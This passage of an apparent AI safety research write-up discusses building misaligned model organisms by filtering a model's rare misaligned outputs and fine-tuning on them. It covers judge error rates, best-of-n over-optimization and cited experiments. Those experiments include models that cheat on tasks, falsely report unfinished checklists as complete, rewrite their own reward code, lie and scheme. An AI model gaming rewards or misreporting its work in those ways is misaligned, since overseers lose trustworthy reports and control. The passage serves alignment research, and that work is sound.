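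Errors add up further when a study counts the requests that produced at least one hit. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, it produces at least one false hit on a share 1 − (1 − f)^K of requests with K answers each. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% error rate and 50 answers per request, which makes 39.5% of requests look like successes when none is. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per request, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would be enough to mark 63% of requests as harmful. They reported only 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. If false positives were equally likely on every request, their judge must have made fewer than about two per 100,000 answers from that model.

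### Adding a second judge

If a second judge with the same r and f has to agree before an output counts, and the two judges err independently, the formula becomes

r²p / (r²p + f²(1 − p))

In the example, ten million draws now yield about 81 real cases and ten false ones, so 89% of the kept outputs are real.

Judges rarely err independently, because whatever misleads one, such as sinister phrasing, is likely to mislead another. If two judges each accept a harmless output with probability f, and their false positives have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability f² + ρf(1 − f). When f is small, even a weak correlation makes the second term much larger than the first.

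Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations by having judges pick the better of two responses. The average was 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models. Among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91% to 93% of the time, it was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Pairs of one leading model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. Putting these values into the example gives:

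| Correlation between false positives | Pair of judges with a similar correlation | Share of kept outputs that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent judges | 89% |
| 0.07 | A leading model and a small open one | 10% |
| 0.21 | Two judges built from small open models | 4% |
| 0.56 | Two leading models from different companies | 1.4% |

The table is only a rough guide, since these judges erred on between 8% and about a third of the comparisons, and their rarest mistakes could be more or less correlated than the table shows. The small open models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so pairing with one of them would give a much higher f than the example assumes.

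Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for equally good independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. A better second filter uses different evidence. If the behavior is deleting files without permission, a program can check whether the files still exist, however dramatically the output is worded.

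### Reading the hits by hand

A researcher who reads 100 randomly chosen hits can estimate the share that is real without knowing r or f. If only one in 100 is real, that will be obvious within minutes. If 89 of the 100 are real, the true share probably lies between 81% and 94%. Reading the hits also shows what the false positives have in common, so the researcher can rewrite the judge's instructions to exclude them.

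Sometimes a person can read every output the first judge flags, which removes the need for a second judge. In the example, the first judge reduces ten million outputs to about 10,090. A person reading one a minute would finish in 168 hours, or about four working weeks, and be left with 90 real cases.

The cases the judge missed are hard to find by hand. The ten missed cases are among almost ten million rejected outputs, so a random sample of a thousand would almost certainly contain none of them. If the judge gives scores, the outputs just below the cutoff are a better place to look.

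Human readers also disagree. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) had two experts rate 52 social media posts for evidence of scheming. The experts' agreement was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus, and averaging its ratings with a second model's didn't help. Dobi and colleagues report that experts who review false positives mostly find borderline cases. A model trained on these cases might learn a milder form of the behavior, so readers need a written rule for judging them.

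### What the definition lets in

A filter can work exactly as specified and still collect the wrong outputs. The profanity task in PosteriorBench showed that a text pattern for a swear word accepts a calm explanation of slang as readily as a tirade.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the definition of success matters under repeated sampling. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an old and small model, 100 times with no jailbreak. A keyword filter that accepted any answer without a stock refusal phrase found at least one success for every request. A trained classifier found one for 80% of the requests, and a Qwen3 model that checked whether an answer was specific and convincing found one for 50%. An informal reading by hand found one for about 42%. Some answers that passed the keyword filter were incoherent text containing words from the request.

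In another of their tests, an attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96% of the time according to the keyword filter and 2.7% according to the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read 50 of the selected answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A model fine-tuned on the keyword filter's hits would have learned to translate requests into English.

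Definitions of scheming also differ. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define it as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which requires both concealment and misalignment. The judge's instructions in *SchemeArena* (2026) cover an agent that pursues "long-term or misaligned objectives" and only "potentially" conceals anything. An agent that openly pursues a long-term goal could count as scheming under the second definition but not the first.

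Whatever the definition, the makeup of the hits depends on how common each kind of output is and how often the judge accepts it. If kind i occurs at rate pᵢ and the judge accepts a share aᵢ of it, its share of the hits is aᵢpᵢ / Σ aⱼpⱼ. The following made-up figures describe a fairly good judge of scheming:

| Kind of output | Occurrences per million | Share accepted | Share of the hits |
|---|---|---|---|
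| Covert pursuit of a misaligned goal | 1 | 90% | 8% |
| Fiction or role-play about a scheming AI | 100 | 5% | 42% |
| Confused claims to have done something | 500 | 1% | 42% |
| Harmless answers in dramatic wording | 1,000 | 0.1% | 8% |

The judge rejects at least 95% of every kind of harmless output, but most of the outputs it accepts are still fiction or the result of confusion. Training on them would produce a model that tells stories about scheming and misreports its own actions.

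Shaffer Shane and colleagues used two filters with opposite instructions to deal with this. They collected about 3.4 million posts from X, most of them irrelevant. The first filter, a cheap model, was told to keep anything doubtful and passed 183,420 posts. The second was given a list of common false positives and told to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. It kept 895 posts, about one in 205 of those it read. The second filter would probably also discard some real scheming that looked like an error, so obvious cases are overrepresented among the posts it kept.

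Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could misbehave in ways a judge would miss. A filter can collect only the misbehavior its judge detects, so fine-tuning on these outputs produces a model whose misbehavior is easy for that judge to spot. That model is a poor test of whether the judge would catch a subtler one.

The trained model's misbehavior may also come to depend on incidental features of the hits. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Similarly, if a researcher mixes ordinary data with hits that are mostly stories, or mostly from one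 prompt, the trained model may misbehave only in stories or on prompts like that one.

### Cutoffs for coherence and alignment

Many studies of emergent misalignment use the same filter. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, becomes misaligned more generally. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

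The coherence cutoff is there because a judge may give gibberish a low alignment score. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that without a cutoff, the measured rate of misalignment would rise whenever a model became less fluent. Angell and colleagues used a similar rule for sycophancy and hallucination, requiring scores of at least 50 for both the trait and coherence.

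The cutoff removes more output from some models than from others. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o still averaged 95.8 for coherence after training on insecure code, while Qwen3.5 averaged 42.5, so the cutoff would discard little of GPT-4o's output but much of Qwen3.5's. Incoherence also doesn't show that the training data was bad, because a Qwen3 model averaged only 45.6 after training on secure code.

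Plain sampling at temperature 1 also produces some incoherent text, and misbehavior may be especially common in that text. If so, a coherence cutoff would keep only the fluent minority of misaligned outputs. The fine-tuned model would then misbehave more fluently than the original usually does, and someone could mistake that fluency for evidence of a deliberate motive. Researchers who use a cutoff can guard against this by reporting how many otherwise acceptable hits it removed.

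The wording of the coherence test can also make a filter for deception discard some of the lies it is supposed to collect. In the version printed in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a perfect score requires an answer with no hallucinations, but the judge is also told not to consider whether the answer is correct. A fluent lie might lose points under the first rule or get a high score under the second.

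Moving a filter's cutoff can greatly change how many examples it keeps. After removing duplicates, Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 698 incidents that scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming, but only 30 of those scored 7 or more. A researcher who trained on only those 30 would be using more blatant examples.

Studies also differ in which answers they count when they calculate a rate. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are refusals, 20 are incoherent, 5 are misaligned and 15 are fine. The misalignment rate is 5% of all answers, about 6% of the coherent ones and 25% of the coherent answers that aren't refusals. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) leaves out refusals, incoherent answers and unrelated code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts refusals when refusing is the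 right response, as with dangerous requests, and leaves them out when the judge has to compare an answer with a known fact.

Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could show very different mixtures of misaligned behaviors. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. A filter that accepts anything "misaligned" will collect whichever behaviors the sampled model shows most often, so a researcher who wants deception needs to give the judge a definition of deception.

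### Random hits and the highest-scoring output

Best-of-n sampling changes the relative probabilities of the outputs it favors, whereas a yes-or-no filter preserves the relative probabilities of the outputs it accepts. The formula for best-of-n's KL divergence from the model follows from how the selected output's score ranks.

Let u be the share of the model's draws that score below a given output. For an ordinary draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank of u or lower only if all n draws do, and the probability of that is uⁿ. Differentiating this shows that an output at rank u is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to be the winner as to be an ordinary draw. The KL divergence is the average log of this ratio over winners, and log u averages −1/n over winners, so

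KL(best-of-n ‖ model) = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = one million, this is about 12.8 nats. A filter that accepts one output in a million gives 13.8 nats, one nat more.

The formula is exact if no two draws ever tie. Real judges often give many outputs the same score, which makes the formula an upper bound. For example, if the judge answers only yes or no and accepts one output in 1,000, the best of a million draws is a random accepted output, at a distance of 6.9 nats.

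Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n is essentially the most efficient way to beat the original model's outputs for a given KL divergence. But best-of-n keeps whichever output scores highest, so if the score is flawed, it selects outputs that score well because of the flaws just as efficiently.

Consider a judge that scores outputs from 0 to 100, with these made-up rates:

| Kind of output | Rate | Score |
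|---|---|---|
| Moderately serious misbehavior | 1 in 1,000 | 80 |
| Very serious misbehavior | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| Harmless text that the judge misreads | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

Only very serious misbehavior scores as high as harmless text that is misread as misbehavior. In a sample of 3,000 outputs, the top scorer is real misbehavior about 92% of the time. A sample of a million will contain about ten misread outputs and probably no very serious misbehavior, so the top scorer is harmless about 99% of the time. If a researcher instead keeps every output that scores 80 or more, about 1% of the kept outputs are harmless, whether the sample is large or small.

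This failure, in which pushing a flawed score higher eventually makes the real results worse, is called over-optimization. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on it. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the winner falls short of a good comparison distribution by at most about

C/N + ε√N

where N is the number of draws, C depends on how far the comparison distribution lies from the model's own, and ε is the typical error of the score on ordinary outputs. The first term shrinks because a larger sample contains better outputs. The second grows because a larger sample also contains more outputs that the score gets badly wrong. If ε is 0.01, the second term reaches 1 at 10,000 draws, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. The researchers also construct cases in which the shortfall really does grow with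 √N, up to logarithmic factors.

They observed over-optimization on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N increased, the winning answers' scores kept rising, but their accuracy rose and then fell. The researchers' alternative accepts each answer with a probability that increases with its score, up to a limit. They prove that its guarantee doesn't get worse with more draws. Keeping a random subset of the hits above a fixed cutoff works similarly and is the safer choice for anyone who draws millions of outputs.

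### What repeated rounds add

When a researcher repeats the procedure on the newly trained model with the same filter, the filter's preferences multiply.

Suppose a model's misbehavior is half crude and half subtle, and the judge accepts 90% of the crude cases and 60% of the subtle ones. The hits from one round then have a crude-to-subtle ratio of 1.5 to 1, however many samples are drawn. If the fine-tuned model reproduces that ratio exactly, the next round multiplies it by 1.5 again. The ratio is 7.6 to 1 after five rounds and 58 to 1 after ten, when subtle cases make up less than 2% of the hits.

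Best-of-n compounds even faster. If each new model exactly reproduces the winners of the previous round, k rounds of best-of-n with the same score give the same distribution as one round with n^k draws. Three rounds of best-of-100 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-1,000,000. Collecting 1,000 winners per round takes 300,000 draws over the three rounds, compared with a billion for the single round, but the outputs will exploit the judge's errors just as much.

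Repeating the process can correct the judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. If its false positives were random, the kinds of output it wrongly accepted in the first round would rarely pass again, and a second round would remove most of them. But a judge that consistently mistakes fiction for scheming will accept the new model's fiction too. In the example at the start of this section, over 99% of the first round's hits were false. If those errors were systematic, the second round's hits would be no better, even though nearly every output from the new model would pass the filter.

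Fine-tuning only approximates the distribution of outputs that the filter selects, and its errors carry over to the next round. Drawing every batch of samples from the original model keeps these errors from building up, but each batch then needs as much sampling as the first. If that takes too much compute, the researcher can instead change the judge between rounds and read some of the selected outputs from each round.

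### Checking the filter

The most direct check is to apply a second filter with a different definition to the same stored outputs. For scheming, one filter could require concealment and the other only an action against the user's instructions. If 80% of the hits pass both filters, the definition makes little difference, but if only 5% do, the filters are selecting two different behaviors. Training a model on each behavior and comparing the two models would help decide between the tendency and selection views.

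A control experiment can test whether the procedure itself causes misalignment. The researcher samples the same prompts, collects outputs with an unrelated trait that is about as rare as misalignment, such as mentions of goblins, and fine-tunes a copy of the model on an equal number of them. If this model also scores as misaligned, the cause may be training on rare text, or fine-tuning in general. A second control uses ordinary answers that the filter rejected, taken from the same prompts that produced the misaligned outputs. This requires no extra sampling.

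Recent studies of emergent misalignment use similar controls. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts with well-behaved answers, and misalignment barely increased in these models. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) count a failure as learned only if its increase is statistically significant and larger than the drift they see after training on harmless data.

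Comparing kept and rejected outputs can reveal incidental features. The researcher can check whether the kept outputs are longer, more often fictional, or concentrated on a few prompts. A simple classifier given only such features should have trouble telling kept outputs from rejected ones for the same prompt. If it succeeds, the fine-tuned model may have learned those features too. The researcher should then test the model on prompts with and without them, as Dubiński and colleagues did with fishing trips.

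The judge that selected the training data should also not evaluate the trained model. If the judge misclassifies dramatic wording as scheming, the model will learn to use dramatic wording, and the same judge will classify its outputs as scheming. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a separate evaluator for attacks on models for the same reason.

Reading the collected outputs can't replace testing the trained model, because even carefully read outputs can teach a model something nobody expected. Chen and colleagues asked models to read datasets and predict which failures fine-tuning would cause. On a balanced test where guessing gives 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. A system that combined a model's reading of the data with how often each failure had followed earlier training reached 69.7%.

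## What training on a model's own rare outputs does

For someone building a model organism, mass sampling is worth the compute only if training on the model's unprompted misaligned outputs produces a different model than training on prompted text or another model's outputs. This is true even if every output the filter kept really shows the behavior.

### The first training step

Fine-tuning on an output y moves the model's weights in the direction that raises log p(y) fastest, written ∇ log p(y). Since p(y) · ∇ log p(y) equals ∇p(y), averaging over the hits gives

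Σ p(y | S) · ∇ log p(y) = ∇p(S) / p(S) = ∇ log p(S)

where the sum runs over every y in S. The first step on a large batch of hits is therefore the one that raises the logarithm of the behavior rate fastest.

Without a filter, S contains every possible output, so p(S) is always 1 and the average step from training on the model's own samples is zero. Dubiński and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models on the models' own text. To make sure that training had some effect, they threw out every response containing a word that began with "a".

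If the training text comes from another source instead, the average training step brings the model closer to that source in every respect, including vocabulary, length, formatting and misbehavior.

This calculation covers only the first step, because once the weights change, the hits are samples from an older model. A few hundred hits also give only a rough estimate of the average, and repeated passes over them can lead to overfitting, as Xun and colleagues found.

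### Reasons to expect a difference, and doubts

A model can predict its own rare misaligned outputs nearly as easily as its ordinary text. If these outputs make up one in a million samples and are otherwise as varied as ordinary ones, their total loss is on average 13.8 nats higher, which is 0.07 nats per token for a 200-token output. Training on them should therefore need only a small change to the model, which should do less damage to its other abilities than a large one.

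The case for broader generalization is more speculative. In an online discussion of model organisms, one researcher argued that on-policy training limits forgetting and instills a behavior more deeply. The researcher also thought it plausible that the behavior would better survive later training, but conceded that there was no direct evidence.

Another researcher doubted that plain samples differ much from samples the same model writes under a different prompt. The researcher's team had compared the two in earlier work on why fine-tuning damages a model's abilities, and had seen no difference. On this view, which model wrote the text matters much more than the prompt.

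The doubt is reasonable for behaviors that look much the same with or without an instruction. It is less convincing for behaviors like the profanity in PosteriorBench, where the prompted outputs were hostile outbursts and the profane outputs the model produced without an instruction were calm definitions.

### Expert iteration on tasks that reward cheating

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that comes close to the full procedure. GPT-4o mini, a small model, was given a series of tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The first rewarded agreeing with a user's philosophical views, and the second rewarded overrating a user's bad poems. The third and fourth rewarded reporting that an incomplete checklist was complete, and differed only in how they presented the checklist. In the third, it came with a note that the user would double-check.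 In a fifth task, used only for testing, the model could rewrite the code that computed its own reward.

The researchers ran one round of expert iteration on each task, starting from the model that the previous task had produced. They stopped a run if a task gave fewer than ten successes. With one attempt per sample, two of the three runs stopped after the second task. The third run went further:

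| Latest task trained on | Training examples | Cheating on the third task | Cheating on the fourth task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Philosophical agreement | 282 | 0% | 0% |
| Poem ratings | 59 | 0.20% | 1.07% |
| Checklist with a note | 19 | not tested | 84.66% |

Training on 19 examples of a behavior with a rate of about one in 500 raised its rate from 1% to 85% on a task the model had never trained on. The two checklist tasks are nearly identical, so the model mostly had to repeat the same behavior. It didn't learn a more sophisticated version, and in 1,024 attempts it never altered the checklist to hide the false report or rewrote its reward code.

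McKee-Reid and colleagues also collected successes a different way, by giving the model up to five attempts in one context. After each failure, the model saw its reward and wrote a reflection on how to do better. Sampling this way finds behavior that single attempts miss. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini never cheated on the fourth task in 10,240 single attempts, but it cheated in about 2% of sessions with repeated attempts.

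With the same budget of output tokens, two of the three runs that used repeated attempts produced a model that rewrote its own reward code, though very rarely. None of the single-attempt runs did. The model wrote the successful attempts itself, but often after feedback that the plain task doesn't include. This makes them closer to prompted samples than to unprompted ones, yet they led to the worse behavior.

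This is weak evidence against the idea that unprompted hits generalize further. Repeated attempts also let more runs reach the later tasks, and extra training on cheating could explain the result just as well. Chance could also explain much of it, because each method had three runs and training sets had as few as ten examples.

### A model's own lies and another model's lies

Dubiński and colleagues made a more direct comparison while studying inoculation prompting. In this technique, the training data includes an instruction that makes bad behavior look acceptable, in the hope that the model won't misbehave without it. They told models to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, and a judge kept only confident wrong answers. Then they fine-tuned each model on either its own wrong answers or another model's, always with the instruction included.

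Finally, they asked general questions unrelated to trivia. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers when the training instruction was present.

| Model trained | Version of the experiment | Its own lies | Another model's lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No words starting with "a" | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | No words starting with "a" | about 12% | about 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | No "was", at least 12 words | 2.3% | 11.5% |
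| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Lying framed as a game | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Lying framed as a game | 15.1% | 16.1% |

Where the source mattered, misalignment spread less when a model was trained on its own lies than on another model's. The same was true of code. GPT-4.1 was trained to write insecure programs for a user who said they were for teaching. Training on another model's programs led it to give misaligned answers to 8.0% of general questions with a similar classroom framing, but training on its own programs had no such effect.

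A finer comparison used lies from five models, sorted by how well the model being trained could predict them. As the lies became less predictable, DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rose from 0.2% to 8.7% before falling to 7.4%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 2.7% to 15.8%.

However, the trend appeared only when the training data included the instruction. Without it, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18% to 25% of the time regardless of the lies' source, with a slight tendency toward more misalignment after training on the lies most predictable to it. Qwen3-32B showed no strong trend. The version without the instruction is more relevant to misaligned outputs collected by sampling, because no instruction explains those either. It provides little evidence that the source matters, and what evidence there is suggests that training on a model's own text spreads misalignment more broadly.

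These experiments also filtered much less than a search for rare outputs would. The rule about the letter "a" passed 43% of GPT-4.1's responses, so by itself it moved the training data only about 0.8 nats from what the instructed model would write. A one-in-a-million filter moves it 13.8 nats. Results for Qwen3-32B hint that this difference could matter. Training Qwen3-32B on its own lies produced about 12% misalignment when the word filter passed 22% of them, but only 2.3% when a different filter passed 45%. The two filters also selected for different things, so the amount of filtering may not explain the gap.

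Anyone training a reasoning model this way must also decide whether to include the reasoning that precedes each misaligned output. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on Qwen's lies along with Qwen's reasoning, 3.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning. They think the reasoning helped because it gave an innocent explanation for the lies, which was that the user wanted a wrong answer. The reasoning before an unprompted deception might give a hostile explanation instead, so including it could increase misalignment.

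### Self-training with no filter for misbehavior

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* found that fine-tuning a model on its own answers can change its alignment when an ordinary reward model selects the answers. The researchers tested model organisms with four kinds of failure. Each organism wrote new answers, a selection method chose among them, and the researchers fine-tuned the organism on the chosen ones.

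Two tests are especially relevant here. In greedy self-training, the organism generates one answer to each prompt by greedy decoding and is then trained on all of them. In the other test, the organism generates several answers and a separate reward model picks the best. Each figure below comes from 20 runs, with the average change in percentage points in brackets.

| Failure | Average rate at the start | Runs that improved, greedy self-training | Runs that improved, reward-model selection |
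|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flawed tests | 76% | 70% (−7.1) | 65% (−6.2) |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 80% (−0.8) | 75% (−0.5) |
| Relying on irrelevant cues | 40% | 40% (+1.2) | 40% (+1.7) |
| Agreeing with users' mistakes | 78% | 30% (−0.7) | 10% (+1.5) |

Reward-model selection made 18 of the 20 sycophantic model organisms more sycophantic, though only slightly on average. The direction of change also depended on the starting model. Across the study's five main selection methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in an 8-billion-parameter base model but hardly changed in the version trained to follow instructions. Exploiting flawed tests became more common in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23 points, whereas it had usually become rarer in smaller models.

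The paper also describes when selection should matter. Let η(s) be the chance that an output with score s is misaligned. Choosing the highest-scoring output increases misalignment if η rises with s and reduces it if η falls. In most of the experiments η was nearly flat, so choosing among answers should have done little. In one of them, training on a single answer per prompt cut the exploitation of tests by 22%, while choosing the best of eight had no effect. The researchers conclude that the main cause was a shift in the kind of text the organism trained on.

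Greedy answers overrepresent what the model is most likely to say, so training on them strengthens its existing tendencies. This is consistent with the result that a model learns nothing on average from its own unselected samples, because that result applies to random samples, not greedy ones.

A filter for misbehavior is the extreme case of a rising η. If the filter makes no mistakes, η is 0 for every output it rejects and 1 for every output it accepts, so there is strong reason to expect amplification. However, the model organisms in this study already misbehaved in 18% to 78% of cases on average, and nobody has repeated the tests on a model that misbehaves in one case in a million.

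### Training without the misaligned samples

If misalignment grows while a model trains on its own outputs, an obvious explanation is that a few of those outputs were bad and training made them more common. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this explanation in on-policy distillation. A student model writes the responses, and a teacher model reports how likely it would have been to write each token. Training then reduces the average of

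log student(y) − log teacher(y)

over the student's own responses. This average is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. The students started out well aligned. The teachers were copies that the researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers.

In one version, a judge scored every student response for alignment and coherence before the training step and removed those that scored too low. This took out 15% to 20% of the responses. The final rates of misaligned answers were almost the same:

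| Student | Low-scoring responses removed | All responses kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 33.8% | 34.4% |

The teacher could therefore pass on its misalignment without the students' openly bad responses, because its preferences affected every token, including those in harmless answers.

The experiment shows that one source of misalignment works without visible bad examples. It leaves open how much those examples can do alone, so it doesn't show that amplifying rare outputs is ineffective. The amplification procedure has no teacher, and its only signal is the choice of hits. Without the hits, training on the remaining samples has almost no effect on the model on average.

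Askin and colleagues also fine-tuned students directly on the teachers' text, after a judge had removed the misaligned responses. The Llama students still gave misaligned answers 29.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for their teachers. Harmless-looking text from a misaligned model could therefore pass on the misalignment. In repeated rounds, a researcher who needs harmless text to dilute the misaligned outputs or to train a control model should sample it from the original model.

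### How far the behavior spreads

Rare misaligned outputs tend to come from a few prompts, so it matters whether a model trained on them also misbehaves on other kinds of prompt. Askin and colleagues studied this with questions on three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). Misalignment spread more easily to a new topic than to a new task. When a teacher had learned to give bad medical advice, its Llama student gave misaligned answers to 85.8% of requests for medical advice and 63.5% of requests for financial advice, but to only 18.0% of requests to summarize medical text.

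Part of the difference comes from the prompts, since a request for a summary leaves less room for a coherent harmful answer than an open question. Still, a researcher who wants a model organism that misbehaves widely would do better to collect misaligned outputs from several kinds of task than from many topics within one kind.

The same study has some evidence that a prior tendency can make learned misbehavior spread further. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences in which every task had two valid answers, one standing for misalignment. After aligning the models to the other answer, they fine-tuned each one to give the "misaligned" answer on a single task and topic. For a hard task, raising the misaligned answer's share of the original training data from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread to other tasks and topics, from about 7% to 15%. For an easy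 task, raising the share made almost no difference.

The result for the hard task is what the tendency view would predict. The models had learned to suppress an answer they once gave often, and the more of it they had seen, the more it returned. But that answer always made up at least about a third of the data, so this case is far from one where a model shows a behavior once in a million outputs.

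### Whether unrelated training removes the behavior

Unrelated training can remove the behavior of other model organisms besides small sleeper agents. Researchers built organisms with 15 different hidden behaviors, such as insulting the user whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. They then fine-tuned these organisms on another model's answers, written in the style of a pirate. When the misbehavior came from a fixed system prompt, this training removed it without making the model worse at math.

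Organisms with the behavior trained into them retained it better, especially if the researchers had updated all the weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. With the best methods, pirate training reduced the bad behavior by only about 25% on average before the model lost a tenth of its mathematical ability. Retention also depended on the behavior, and some behaviors were fragile even after full training.

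Emergent misalignment seems easy to undo. In tests by Askin and colleagues, training on good answers from almost any one topic and task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever topic and task had caused it. Distillation from an aligned teacher reduced a Llama model's misaligned answers from 75.3% to 0.4%. The rate fell to 3.3% even when the distillation used the same harmful text that had misaligned the model.

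Further training can also make an organism appear aligned when some prompts still produce misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. Its misaligned answers to ordinary questions fell to nearly zero. When the researchers asked for answers in a format resembling the code, 0.41% were still misaligned, about ten times the rate on ordinary questions. Robustness tests of an organism made from hits should therefore include the prompts that produced the hits.

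Training on hits may or may not make a model organism's behavior more likely to survive later training. If it mainly strengthens something the model could already do, later training on unrelated text might not remove the behavior. But if it changes the weights only slightly, another small change might reverse it. We can't tell from the pirate experiments which is right, because their training data came mostly from models that researchers had prompted to show the behavior.

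### Telltale traces and lost ability

Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the trait a researcher wants to study. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, tested three families of model organisms and found that most had less coherent preferences than the models they were trained from. Many also became worse at following instructions, even where their scores on a standard knowledge test barely changed.

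The clearest problem was leaked training text. Some of the models in AuditBench, a set of models with hidden quirks, had been trained on invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 texts that Arcadia Alignment collected from these models, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 such texts, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's secret quirk as if it were a documented fact, so an auditor could discover the quirk just by having the model generate text.

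Some readers thought the word "fried" was too strong. One critic pointed out that a model trained to be poetic or flattering would be expected to follow precise instructions less well, and that the losses on the knowledge test were very small. Arcadia Alignment had also found that one AuditBench model often failed to use its reasoning format properly. An AuditBench developer replied that the team had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, which probably explained the failure. These objections don't apply to the leaked text, which the first critic agreed was a problem for testing auditors.

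Hits should be less prone to this, since they contain no invented names and no other model's style. One commenter on the note suggested a similar procedure, "sampling for rare but still on-policy responses that you want", as a gentler way to build organisms.

An organism trained on hits could still be detected, though. Another commenter described a method that collects many texts from an organism and ranks them by how much better the organism predicts them than a trusted reference model does. For many public organisms, texts that reveal the trained behavior appear among the top 10 or 100.

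Consider an ideal organism that shows a one-in-a-million behavior in 1% of its outputs and otherwise matches the original model exactly. Every hit is then 10,000 times as likely under the organism as under the original, and every other output is about 1% less likely. With the original model as the reference, the ranking would put all the hits at the top. No choice of training data can prevent this, because the organism has to show the behavior more often than the original does. Training on hits merely avoids adding further clues.

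To protect the model's other abilities, a researcher can mix the misaligned outputs with ordinary outputs from the original model. At first, training on the ordinary outputs has no effect on average, but once the weights have changed, it pulls the model back toward its old behavior. The misbehavior may then become limited to particular contexts. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture containing 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for a code-like format. A model like this keeps its abilities and its misbehavior is harder to detect, so it suits some auditing tests but is a bad choice for studying misbehavior in everyday use.

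### A fair comparison

No published experiment has compared how far a behavior spreads, and how well it lasts, when one copy of a model is trained on rare, unprompted examples of it and another copy on prompted examples. The materials for a small experiment exist. Xun and colleagues collected a small model's unprompted claims of having a body, and the same model can produce such claims on request.

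The two training sets would need the same prompts, the same number of examples and similar lengths. Training should stop when both models show the behavior equally often. Otherwise, the behavior might seem more deeply rooted in one model just because that model had more training. A third copy could be trained on prompted outputs chosen to be as probable under the original model as the hits are. If that copy matched the one trained on hits, researchers could select prompted outputs this way instead of mass sampling, using less compute.

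## How low a rate can still count as a tendency

Whether training brings out a tendency that the original model already had depends on what counts as a tendency. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) quotes a definition of propensities as "systematic tendencies in model behavior", which sets no minimum rate. That paper builds on *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses a model's results on many tasks to estimate where the model falls on a scale for a trait such as risk aversion. One odd answer in a million would hardly change that estimate.

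A researcher could apply at least five standards to decide whether a rare behavior counts as a tendency. The table shows the result of each for a behavior that occurs once in a thousand outputs and for one that occurs once in a million.

| Standard | One in a thousand | One in a million |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is above zero | Passes | Passes |
| The behavior appears in expected use, at a million queries a day | Passes, with about 1,000 cases a day | Passes, with about one case a day |
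| The rate is clearly above that of a comparison model | Takes about 47,000 samples from each model to check | Takes about 47 million from each |
| The rate holds up across 100 wordings | Takes about a million samples to check | Takes about a billion |
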